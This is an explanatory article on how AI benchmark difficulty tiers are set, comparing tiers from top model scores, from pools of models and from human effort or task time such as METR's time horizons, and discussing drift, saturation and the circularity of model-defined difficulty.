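# Setting benchmark difficulty tiers from the best model's score at release

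## What a difficulty tier is and how a top score produces one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of marking the results. The items of SWE-bench, for instance, are problem reports from real software projects, and a model passes one by changing the code to fix the problem. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to *AI benchmarking* (2025), an article from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people use benchmarks to compare models, measure performance and track progress.

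A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. The same results give each item a pass rate, which is the share of models that got it right or, where one model tried it many times, the share of attempts that succeeded. A leaderboard is a public table of models ranked by score. The top score is the highest score anyone has reported for any model by a stated date. This figure can be unreliable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that a benchmark may have several leaderboards with different test set-ups and marking criteria, and that many leaderboards are not regularly updated and may omit new models.

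Makers and cataloguers of benchmarks often assign a difficulty tier, such as easy, medium or difficult, to an item or a whole benchmark. Tiers help people choose items that a small, cheap model will sometimes pass or that a new flagship model will sometimes fail. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) counts correct difficulty labels among the marks of a good benchmark because they let users split it into subsets for models of different ability. Tiers also help people interpret scores, since 60% on a hard test is a different achievement from 60% on an easy one. Finally, tiers summarise progress for readers who will never look at the items, and an outdated label probably does the most harm when used this way.

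### The threshold rule

The simplest way to produce a tier needs only a top score and two cut-offs. Write $s$ for the top score and choose cut-offs $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$. The benchmark is

- difficult if $s < a$,
- medium if $a \le s \le b$,
- easy if $s > b$.

A tier is set at release if the cataloguer applies the rule to the scores available at publication and never reapplies it.

The most similar published rule has one cut-off instead of two. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report on their models, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any of those models had reached 80%. By that rule, 27 of the 52 were saturated. An informal ranking by the blogger alby13 (2025) has several tiers, based on how leading models performed as of July 2025, and lists the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath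 first in the most extreme tier. The 30% and 70% cut-offs in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any published catalogue.

Suppose that three benchmarks appear on the same day, and that a year later somebody looks up the top scores again.

| Benchmark | Top score at release | Tier at release | Top score a year later | Tier by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | difficult | 75% | easy |
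| B | 55% | medium | 88% | easy |
| C | 84% | easy | 95% | easy |

The questions in these benchmarks have not changed. If the cataloguer keeps the old labels, A remains "difficult" even though the best model gets three-quarters of it right, and the gap between tier and performance, known as drift, will keep growing. Applying the rule again would bring the labels up to date but make them all the same, even though the best model still makes five times as many errors on A as on C.

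As long as its items and marking stay the same, a benchmark can move from difficult to medium to easy but never back, because the top score is a running maximum that new models can raise but not lower. The top score also partly reflects luck. On a test of 100 items, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and when a dozen models of that ability take the test, the luckiest one sets the top score. A benchmark close to a cut-off can therefore change tier without any model having become better.

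The cut-offs are a choice, and a pair that suits one field may be useless in another. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) analysed 19 image-recognition datasets and, for 18 of them, took the top leaderboard entry on 23 September 2024 as the best available accuracy. The best accuracies ranged from 71.7% on Places205 (photographs of places) to 99.87% on MNIST (handwritten digits). With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, every dataset would be rated easy, so the tiers would not distinguish between them.

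### Tiers for items, and pools of models

A single item needs a different rule, because one attempt by one model gives only a pass or a fail. The crudest rule is to divide items by whether one strong model passes them. The blogger ezyang (2025) adds a task to a personal benchmark of everyday tasks only if a state-of-the-art model has failed it, and is content for the benchmark to saturate later, since that would mean models had improved at those tasks.

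Keeping only the items a model fails seems fine for a personal benchmark, but it is a problem for a public one because those failures are partly chance. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 considers a draft benchmark on which a frontier model gets 70% of items right. If those items are discarded and the rest published, the launch score is 0%. If different models' errors were independent, a new model of the same ability would score 70% on the published items. Real models tend to fail on the same items, as shash42 acknowledges, so the actual jump would be smaller, but any randomness in the original failures can still make later scores climb faster than ability.

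Using several models to set the tiers reduces the effect of chance. *RealMath* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, rates a question hard if none of four models answered it correctly, medium if one or two did, and easy if three or four did. On its questions from computer science papers, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on the easy ones and 11.7% on the hard ones. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better on medium questions (75%) than on easy ones (71.4%), which *RealMath* attributes to the different numbers of questions in the two tiers. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of how models handle very long documents, uses five strong, five middling and five weak models so that its tiers don't depend on the quirks of any single one. After the harder items are set aside, an item is moderate if at most one of the five weak models answers it correctly, and easy otherwise.

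One reason to base difficulty on scores rather than estimates is that a model's errors seem to carry information about difficulty that its estimates lack. Yuan and colleagues tested this on questions in the style of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using the average error rate of a set of models as the true difficulty. When they asked GPT-4o mini to write questions at stated levels of difficulty, those levels had almost no correlation with the true ones (0.021). Asking the model to rate the questions after writing them raised the correlation to 0.089, and having it answer each question several times and counting the misses raised it to 0.415. That is still a loose fit, and the comparison favours methods based on model results because the true difficulty was itself measured that way.

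A pool has its own weakness, because somebody has to choose its members. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit that builds exam questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, uses a pool to measure difficulty. It calls the resulting difficulty "panel-dependent" and warns that this difficulty may reflect ambiguous questions or the make-up of the panel.

Scores from a pool of models can also be used to grade a whole benchmark. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 downloadable models on intent classification, the task of working out what a user wants from a short request. It counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models exceed 80%. On SNIPS, 32 of the 41 did, including BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% there but very poorly on other tests. On Powerplay11, the best model reached only 53.7%. Deveci and Ataman's 80% line would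 agree with this majority rule on both benchmarks. The two rules can disagree when one model is far ahead of the rest. If one model scores 85% on a benchmark and the other forty score 60%, the benchmark has crossed Deveci and Ataman's line but is far from saturated under the majority rule. Which rule is more useful depends on whether the reader cares about the abilities of the best model or of an ordinary one.

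### Headroom and saturation

Headroom is the distance between the top score and the highest possible score. If that maximum is 100%, benchmark A in the example had 78 points of headroom at release and 25 a year later, while C went from 16 points to 5. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) calls a benchmark on which the top model scores 80% at launch "already dead" and recommends a starting accuracy between 0.1% and 10% for frontier models. The paper draws on advice from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench. By that standard, even A was too easy at release, with a top score of 22%.

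A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes this to items that stop being informative as models improve, starting with the easiest, because an item that every model passes does not help compare them. Deveci and Ataman use the term more loosely, for any benchmark on which a model has reached 80%. Akhtar and colleagues require the leading models' scores to be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. When the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call it stagnation.

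Their measure of separation starts from the five highest scores. Take the gap between the best and the fifth best, $s_1 - s_5$, and divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio $R$. The saturation index is then

$$S = \exp(-R^2),$$

which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. In estimating the noise, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items by its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison.

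Two invented cases show how this index differs from a difficulty tier. On a benchmark of 400 items with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, the index is about 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues label "high". If those scores are instead 22% and 19%, the index rises to about 0.95, or "very high", even though the models fail most of the items. Akhtar and colleagues are aware of this, and treat a tight cluster of low scores as stagnation, from which a benchmark may recover when a new type of model arrives. The threshold rule sets a tier from the top score alone, so a "difficult" benchmark may be unable to rank the leading models, and an "easy" one may still rank them well if their scores are spread widely enough between 70% and 100%.

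### Relative labels and outside criteria

Educational testing distinguishes norm-referenced from criterion-referenced measurement. Norm-referenced measurement compares a candidate with other candidates, as when a teacher gives the top tenth of the class an A whatever they scored. Criterion-referenced measurement compares the candidate with a standard set in advance, as in a driving test, where everyone might pass on a given day, or no one. The same distinction applies to grading the difficulty of tests. A tier based on the top score is norm-referenced. Its norm group is the models of a particular month, so "difficult" means difficult for those models. A tier based on an outside criterion, such as the number of steps in a solution, is criterion-referenced and does not change when a new model appears.

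Human results fall between the two. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) measured the difficulty of mathematics competition problems by the percentage of students who solved each one. Strictly speaking, this measure is also norm-referenced, since it depends on which students entered the competition. But it is stable, because the group of students is fixed and later cohorts do not improve by fifty points in a year.

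A stable difficulty label stays the same when models' scores change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has broken down models' results on competition mathematics by a difficulty scale made for human contests. At the time of GPT-5, several models scored above 95% at each rating from 2 to 5, and the best score at rating 6 was 69%. Even if a later model scores 100% at rating 6, those problems will still be rated 6.

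A difficulty label that stays fixed may still be a poor match for what models find hard, even when it is first assigned. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labeled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps required. If the labels had matched what models find hard, accuracy should have fallen steadily from easy to hard. It did so for only three of the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest drop among them, from 83.1% to 68.8%.

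There are four competing views on how to set a difficulty tier. The first is that difficulty is whatever current models get wrong, and *LongBench Pro* argues that such labels let benchmarks and model capabilities evolve together. The second is that difficulty should be set by human effort or by features of the task. *OJBench* (2025), for example, sorts programming problems by the votes and results of human contestants. The third is that difficulty should be estimated on one scale from the results of many models, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does by fitting model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. The fourth is that tiers go out of date, so each one should be dated and renewed. A report in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* similarly proposes a capability threshold based on a reference model,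 with the approach updated every six months.

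## The view that difficulty should be set by what current models get wrong

The argument for grading items by model results is that benchmarks are meant to measure models, so the relevant difficulty is difficulty for models. The most direct evidence of that is a record of which items models fail. On this view, a question that any schoolchild can answer but every model gets wrong is a hard question.

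The point matters because the usual measures of human difficulty suggest that people and models struggle with different items. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used public leaderboard results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to estimate how hard each item was for models. They then compared these estimates with school grade, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer. Most correlations were weak. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length on competition mathematics problems (MATH), and 0.49, for reasoning steps on school word problems (GSM8K). Neither held up on other benchmarks. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and longer answers went with slightly easier questions on MMLU-Pro (−0.28). None of these measures records how many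 people got an item right, so the result counts more against these stand-ins for human difficulty than against human difficulty itself.

Human ratings also take time and vary from one rater to the next. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025), a paper about ordering training data, argues that annotators disagree with one another, cannot label the millions of examples that training needs, and may misjudge what is hard for a neural network. The objection about numbers is weaker for benchmarks, which have thousands of items, but rating some of them would still take a lot of time. The documents in *LongBench Pro* run to about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is longer than most novels, and a rater has to read a document before judging a question about it. Using model results takes almost no extra work, because the benchmark's makers have to run the models anyway.

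Finally, model results show which benchmark items still distinguish between models. Only items that some models pass and others fail affect the ranking, and nobody can be sure which those are without running the models.

### From two simple programs to eight small models

An early and influential example is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from tests for children of about 8 to 13. It is unrelated to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) worried that simple programs could already answer many such questions by matching words. Scores then mostly measured how good those programs were, and researchers had a reason to keep improving them instead of working on reasoning.

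So they ran two of these programs on every question. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence containing words from both the question and an answer option. The other chose the option whose words appeared unusually often near the words of the question. If both programs failed, the question went into the Challenge Set, which has 2,590 questions. The other 5,197 form the Easy Set. A question about what a barometer measures is in the Easy Set, since many sentences on the web link barometers to air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral you can tell by looking at it is in the Challenge Set. The answer is luster, but the collection contained no sentence to that effect, and "mineral" often appears near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

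This split was almost unrelated to school grade. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set. Clark and colleagues wrote that their definition "only approximates the informal goal" of finding hard questions, but defended it as a useful filter.

A year later, dataset builders were using much stronger models as filters, a change that *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls "the adversarial turn". The immediate cause was SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a described scene. The best models scored below 60% when it appeared, and then Google's BERT reached 86%, close to the human score of 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a replacement in *HellaSwag*. They generated wrong endings with a language model, used BERT to distinguish them from the real ones, and kept replacing the endings that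 BERT spotted easily. People scored 95.6% on the result and the best model 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues argued that benchmarks should "co-evolve" with models, so that each generation of models helps to build the next test. But developers were still reporting HellaSwag scores years later, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), although the model that generated its wrong endings is far weaker than current ones.

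Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, applied a similar filter to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that no longer separated the best models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later most of the best models still scored 86–87%. The researchers gave the questions to eight small models and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. Luck alone would rarely remove a question, since eight models guessing independently among four options would produce five or more correct answers on fewer than 3% of questions. But the eight models were not independent, because four were versions of Llama 2. Those four and any one other model were enough to remove a question.

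On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o had the top score, 72.6%, and led GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points, compared with 1 point on MMLU. These results can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Wang and colleagues also added new questions, raised the number of options from four to ten and corrected errors.

Filtering alone can make a gap look larger without adding any evidence that it is real. Suppose model A gets 870 of 1,000 items right, model B gets 860, and both pass the same 800. Removing those 800 items turns 87% against 86% into 35% against 30%, but the comparison still depends on the same 130 items that only one model passed, 70 for A and 60 for B. Filtering does make the test cheaper to run, and it leaves room for new items that might separate the two models better.

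### Four tiers from fifteen models

Clark and colleagues sorted items into two sets, and Wang and colleagues discarded the easy ones. *LongBench Pro* sorts its 1,500 items, half in English and half in Chinese, into four tiers based on three groups of five models. To choose the groups, its makers ranked the models they tested by overall score, divided the ranking into high, middle and low parts, and took strong performers with varied designs from each. The high group consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 reasoning model.

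Write $h$, $m$ and $l$ for the number of models in the high, middle and low groups that answer an item correctly. The makers then assign tiers by successive exclusion:

- Extreme if $h \le 1$,
- Hard if $h \ge 2$ and $m \le 1$,
- Moderate if $h \ge 2$, $m \ge 2$ and $l \le 1$,
- Easy if all three numbers are at least 2.

Once an item has a label, the remaining groups make no difference to it. This can have odd results, as three invented items show.

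| Item | High group correct | Middle group correct | Low group correct | Total correct | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 15 | Hard |
| Q | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 15 | Easy |
| R | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 11 of 15 | Extreme |

Item P is Hard even though every weak model passes it, because the rule stops at the middle group. Item Q is Easy even though its pass rate is much lower. Items like P and R can exist only because stronger models sometimes fail items that weaker ones pass, so "Hard" does not always mean that few models get the item right.

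The argument for the scheme is that difficulty should be set from a "model-centric perspective" rather than by subjective human ratings. *LongBench Pro* contrasts this with *LongBench v2* (2024), an earlier long-document test that had only two labels, easy (192 items) and hard (311 items). Using three groups of models also gives a boundary for each level of ability. The line between Extreme and Hard depends on what the best models can do, and the line between Moderate and Easy depends on what weak models can do.

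The five models in the high group also wrote the first drafts of the questions and reference answers. Human annotators then checked the drafts and counted a question as challenging if at least one of the five models got it wrong. The models' results also determined which questions were Extreme. The direction of the resulting bias in their scores is unclear. A model may do unusually well on a question it drafted, but favouring questions that at least one of the five got wrong pushes their scores down. Their scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of a model that had no part in the process.

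### A continuous difficulty score

Tiers have edges, and one more correct answer can move an item from Extreme to Hard. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, avoided this by giving each item a number. Their benchmark has 25,620 items on traditional Chinese medicine in 13 subtasks, and they computed difficulty from the scores of 14 models as

$$D = (1 - \mu) + 0.5\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score on the item and $\sigma$ measures how much the scores vary between models. The 400 items with the highest $D$ in each subtask form LingLanMedBench-Hard.

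The first term is the average failure rate. The second raises the difficulty of items on which the models disagree, by an amount that depends on what $\sigma$ means. Hua and colleagues call it the variance, though the symbol normally stands for the standard deviation. If each model either passes or fails an item, using the variance gives a difficulty of 1 to an item that all 14 models fail and 0.96 to an item that one model passes. Using the standard deviation, the item that every model fails still has a difficulty of 1, but an item with one pass has 1.06 and an item with two passes has 1.03, so both rank as harder than the item that no model passes. That order has some merit if the aim is to separate models, since an item that every model fails cannot separate them and may have a wrong answer key.

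Taking the top 400 from each subtask also makes "hard" relative to the subtask. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 81.0% on the hard subset of the medical licensing questions, but only 1.6% under strict marking on the hard subset of a task that asked for diagnoses in free text. A reader who sees only the label "hard" can't tell that the first subset is close to solved.

### The circularity objection

The best average score on LingLanMedBench fell from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on the hard subsets, and Hua and colleagues describe such falls as degradation "under increased difficulty". But they chose the items in those subsets because the same 14 models had scored badly on them, so the models would have scored lower there whatever the questions were like.

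If "difficult" means that few models in a pool pass an item, then difficulty can't explain why those models score low on such items. Saying that they score low because the items are difficult amounts to saying that they score low because they score low. For a model outside the pool, the label does imply a testable prediction, that the model will also pass fewer of the difficult items than of the easy ones.

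The chance effect that shash42 described for a single model also occurs with a pool of models, even if no item is harder than any other. If five models each had an independent 50% chance of passing any item, the rule for Extreme would select about 19% of the items. The models would average 17% on those items, but 50% if they took them again.

Several published results show how choosing questions that a program gets wrong lowers that program's score, most clearly when scores fall below chance. The two programs that defined the ARC Challenge Set scored 1% and 2% on its test questions, where blind guessing gives 25%. They scored above zero only because Clark and colleagues gave partial credit for ties. When one of them, a search program, ran again on a different collection of text, its score rose to 20%. It had not become better at science, since it still did no better than guessing. Its score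 rose because the questions had been chosen using the results of the earlier version.

LingLanMedBench has a similar case. On single-choice questions about Chinese patent medicines, Qwen3-14B, which was in the pool, scored 58.9% on the full set and 9.8% on the hard subset. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, an older model outside the pool, scored 41.6% on the full set and 24.8% on the hard subset, about what guessing among four or five options would give. Anyone who compared the two on the hard subset alone would pick the weaker model.

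In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets, using each model in turn as the filter. Their algorithm trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the items, removed the items that the classifiers predicted most reliably, and repeated the process on the rest. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining items. Stronger filters generally produced sets that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter.

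However, performance fell most for the model that did the filtering. No model rose in the ranking on the set it had filtered, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly noise, because a few answers can reorder models whose scores are close together near chance. They advise testing a wide range of models and not measuring a dataset's difficulty with models that helped to make it.

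The model used to filter a benchmark does not always score lowest on it. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag and still scored highest of all the models that Zellers and colleagues tested. Filtering may have lowered its score more than the other models' scores and still left it ahead.

Selection can also hide differences within the pool. *LongBench Pro* argues that its Extreme items reveal the true gap between models, noting that GPT-5 leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 0.2 points on Easy items but by 4.1 on Extreme ones. However, the lead is 7.2 points on Moderate items and 11.0 on Hard ones. One would expect this from the selection rule, because an Extreme item is one that at least four of the top five models failed, which leaves them little room to differ. The Hard tier depends on failures in the middle group, so the top models' scores can vary more. The Hard tier is probably the first place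 to look when comparing the best models.

### Testing the label on other models

People who define difficulty this way can accept most of the objection and reply that the label records which items particular models got wrong at a particular time. Such a record can be useful without explaining why the items are hard. Clark and colleagues treated their definition this way, presenting it as a practical filter and marking the scores of the two programs used to define difficulty as affected by it. The reply is good as long as the label comes with the date and the names of the models, but a label of just "Hard" on a leaderboard omits both.

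The second half of the reply is that anyone can test the label on models that had no part in setting it. Kordi and colleagues, who had estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models, sorted each benchmark's items into ten equal groups by difficulty and then tested Qwen3 models, which had not contributed to the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently as the groups got harder. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect something about the items and not only the quirks of the original models, although earlier Qwen models were probably among those and may share some of Qwen3's weaknesses.

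The ARC labels passed a similar test in 2018. Six systems that were not used to define the Challenge Set all scored between 23% and 28% on it, no better than guessing, and five of them scored between 50% and 61% on the Easy Set. But those five all began by searching for relevant sentences in much the same way as one of the defining programs, so they were likely to fail on the same questions. The sixth, TableILP, used tables of facts instead, and its scores were much closer, at 27% on the Challenge Set and 36% on the Easy Set. This is weak evidence, since a system that gets only 36% on easy questions can't fall far before it reaches chance. But other evidence also suggests that the label partly reflected a weak search method. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) found that the science collection released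 with ARC often contained enough text to support an answer, even when simple searches returned irrelevant sentences.

*LongBench Pro* allows a broader test because it reports scores by tier for 31 models outside its pool of 15. If the labels carry over to these models, each should score highest on Easy items, then Moderate, Hard and Extreme. Scores followed this order for 19 of the 31 models, but not for the other 12, which also had the lowest overall scores. The table shows two models from each group, with scores that include partial credit.

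| Model outside the pool | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.7 | 73.5 | 62.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.4 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 15.6 |

All 12 of the weakest models scored lower on Moderate items than on Hard ones, and the smallest Llama model did best on the Extreme items. The order of exclusion probably explains this. An item counts as Moderate only if at least four of the five weak models in the pool fail it, and other weak models tend to fail the same items. Hard items are chosen based on the middle group's failures, regardless of how weak models do on them. The mix of tasks may also contribute, since it differs between tiers and some tasks give partial credit more freely than others.

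For a weak model, then, the four labels mostly reduce to two, Easy and everything else. The order held for strong models outside the pool, though sometimes only barely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 72.4 on Moderate items and 72.2 on Hard ones. All these models date from roughly the same time as the pool, and several come from the same families, so they are a fairly undemanding test of the labels. A model trained two years later on different data would be a more demanding test, and by the time people look up the labels, they will most likely be comparing models of that kind.

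## The view that difficulty should be fixed by human effort or by features of the task

A difficulty label based on human effort or on features of the task stays the same as models improve, and it helps people interpret a rising score. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise from 20% to 60% in a year. If its items are jobs that take a professional a full day, someone who has never heard of the benchmark can understand what has changed. If we know only that the models of 2024 mostly failed these items, we learn that the new models are better than the old ones, but very little about what they can do.

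An outside anchor also avoids the circularity problem. If models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, that is an empirical finding, because the result could have been different. Model results often don't follow the anchor, as with the school grades and step counts that Kordi and colleagues compared with them. This mismatch is acceptable if the label is meant to describe the task, since it shows how models differ from people, but it is a problem if the label is meant to predict which items a model will fail.

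### Contest results and expert ratings

Contests are a ready source of human data, because many people have already tried the problems under the same conditions. *OJBench* has 232 programming problems, 159 from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and 73 from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. The olympiad problems already had difficulty ratings from a competition website, and *OJBench* labels ratings of 2–3 Easy, 4–5 Medium and 6–7 Hard. The website's users vote only on problems they have solved, so the voters on the hardest problems are probably a small and unusually strong group.

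The ICPC problems had no ratings, so the makers computed a score for each one from the contest records:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accepted submissions}}{\text{all submissions}} \times \frac{\text{teams that attempted the problem}}{\text{all teams}}$$

A problem is Easy if its score is 0.4 or more, Hard if it is 0.1 or less, and Medium otherwise. The score includes the second fraction because teams look problems over before choosing which to try, so a problem that few teams attempt probably looked hard. Here are four invented problems from a contest with 100 teams.

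| Problem | Teams that attempted it | Submissions | Accepted | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | Easy |
| X | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0.33 × 1.00 = 0.33 | Medium |
| Y | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | Medium |
| Z | 60 | 240 | 30 | 0.125 × 0.60 = 0.075 | Hard |

Every team solved X, yet it ranks as harder than W, which a quarter of the teams did not solve. Y and Z were each solved by thirty teams but are in different tiers. This happens because the first fraction counts submissions, not teams, so problems that take several tries rank as harder. Counting submissions is defensible for a benchmark that scores models on single attempts, but it does not quite measure the share of people who can solve the problem.

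Two benchmarks with human-based difficulty tiers are comparable only if they used similar people or a common scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall score on OJBench for single attempts in Python, solved 83.7% of the Easy problems, 61.7% of the Medium ones and 9.5% of the Hard ones. It scored 41.5% on the "hard" problems in LiveCodeBench, an older benchmark made up mostly of interview-level problems. Both labels refer to human difficulty, but a problem that is hard for a job applicant may be routine for an olympiad contestant.

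Epoch AI built a common difficulty scale for school mathematics competitions by combining two sets of expert ratings. Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for such contests, rates whole competitions, or parts of them, on a ten-point scale. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), rates individual olympiad problems in steps of five on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS). The combined scale also covers two American contests, the AIME and the harder USAMO.

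| Rating | Problems |
|---|---|
| 2 | AIME, questions 1–3 |
| 3 | AIME, questions 4–6 |
| 4 | AIME, questions 7–10 |
| 5 | AIME, questions 11–13 |
| 6 | AIME, questions 14–15 |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 |

An AIME question's rating depends only on its position in the exam, so an unusually easy question 14 still counts as a 6. Above that level, the ratings depend on the judgement of one very experienced coach.

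Epoch AI used this scale to describe how difficult a problem the best models of 2025 could solve. The experimental models that reached gold-medal standard at that year's IMO solved its three problems rated 7 and both of those rated 8, but not the one rated 9. The scale also helped to show that GPT-5 lacked reliability at rating 6, where it scored well below 100% but solved every problem at least once in four attempts. The weakness is the small number of problems. There were four at rating 6, and the conclusion that models could not yet solve problems rated 9 was based on three.

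The problems in FrontierMath have no contest records, because mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark. *FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that rates each problem by the background a solver needs, from high-school to research level, the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas (called creativity), and the hours it would then take to work out the answer (called execution). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, sorts the problems into four tiers, from undergraduate to research mathematics. The hours are estimates, and a mathematician who has built a problem around one clever idea may not notice an easier solution.

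### The time a skilled person needs

Time is a useful measure of difficulty because everyone knows its units. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen items from SWE-bench and kept 500 that they judged sound. The developers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, using four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. They put only 45 of the 500 items above one hour. A model could therefore score 91% without making any repair estimated to take an engineer more than an hour, which is easy to miss from the overall score alone.

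METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the time instead of estimating it, at least where it can. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the models get. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, for example, the human time is 60 minutes. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to human time. The curve can be written

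$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t),$$

where $P$ is the chance of success on a task with human time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly 50%, so $h$ is called the model's 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7 (both invented), the formula gives a 67% chance on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

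*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. METR puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

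The interval is so wide because the benchmark was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. METR (2026) was already working on raising the ceiling of its measurements when it released the enlarged set of tasks behind these later figures. By May 2026 it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. An outside anchor stops a label from drifting, but the benchmark can still saturate, so somebody has to supply longer tasks to tell the best models apart.

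METR published its next version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra says they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

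A tier based on model scores can't provide an estimate like "about a working week". But that estimate is an average over many tasks and may be quite wrong for any one of them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing that a task takes a person two hours would therefore not have helped much in predicting whether GPT-5 could do it.

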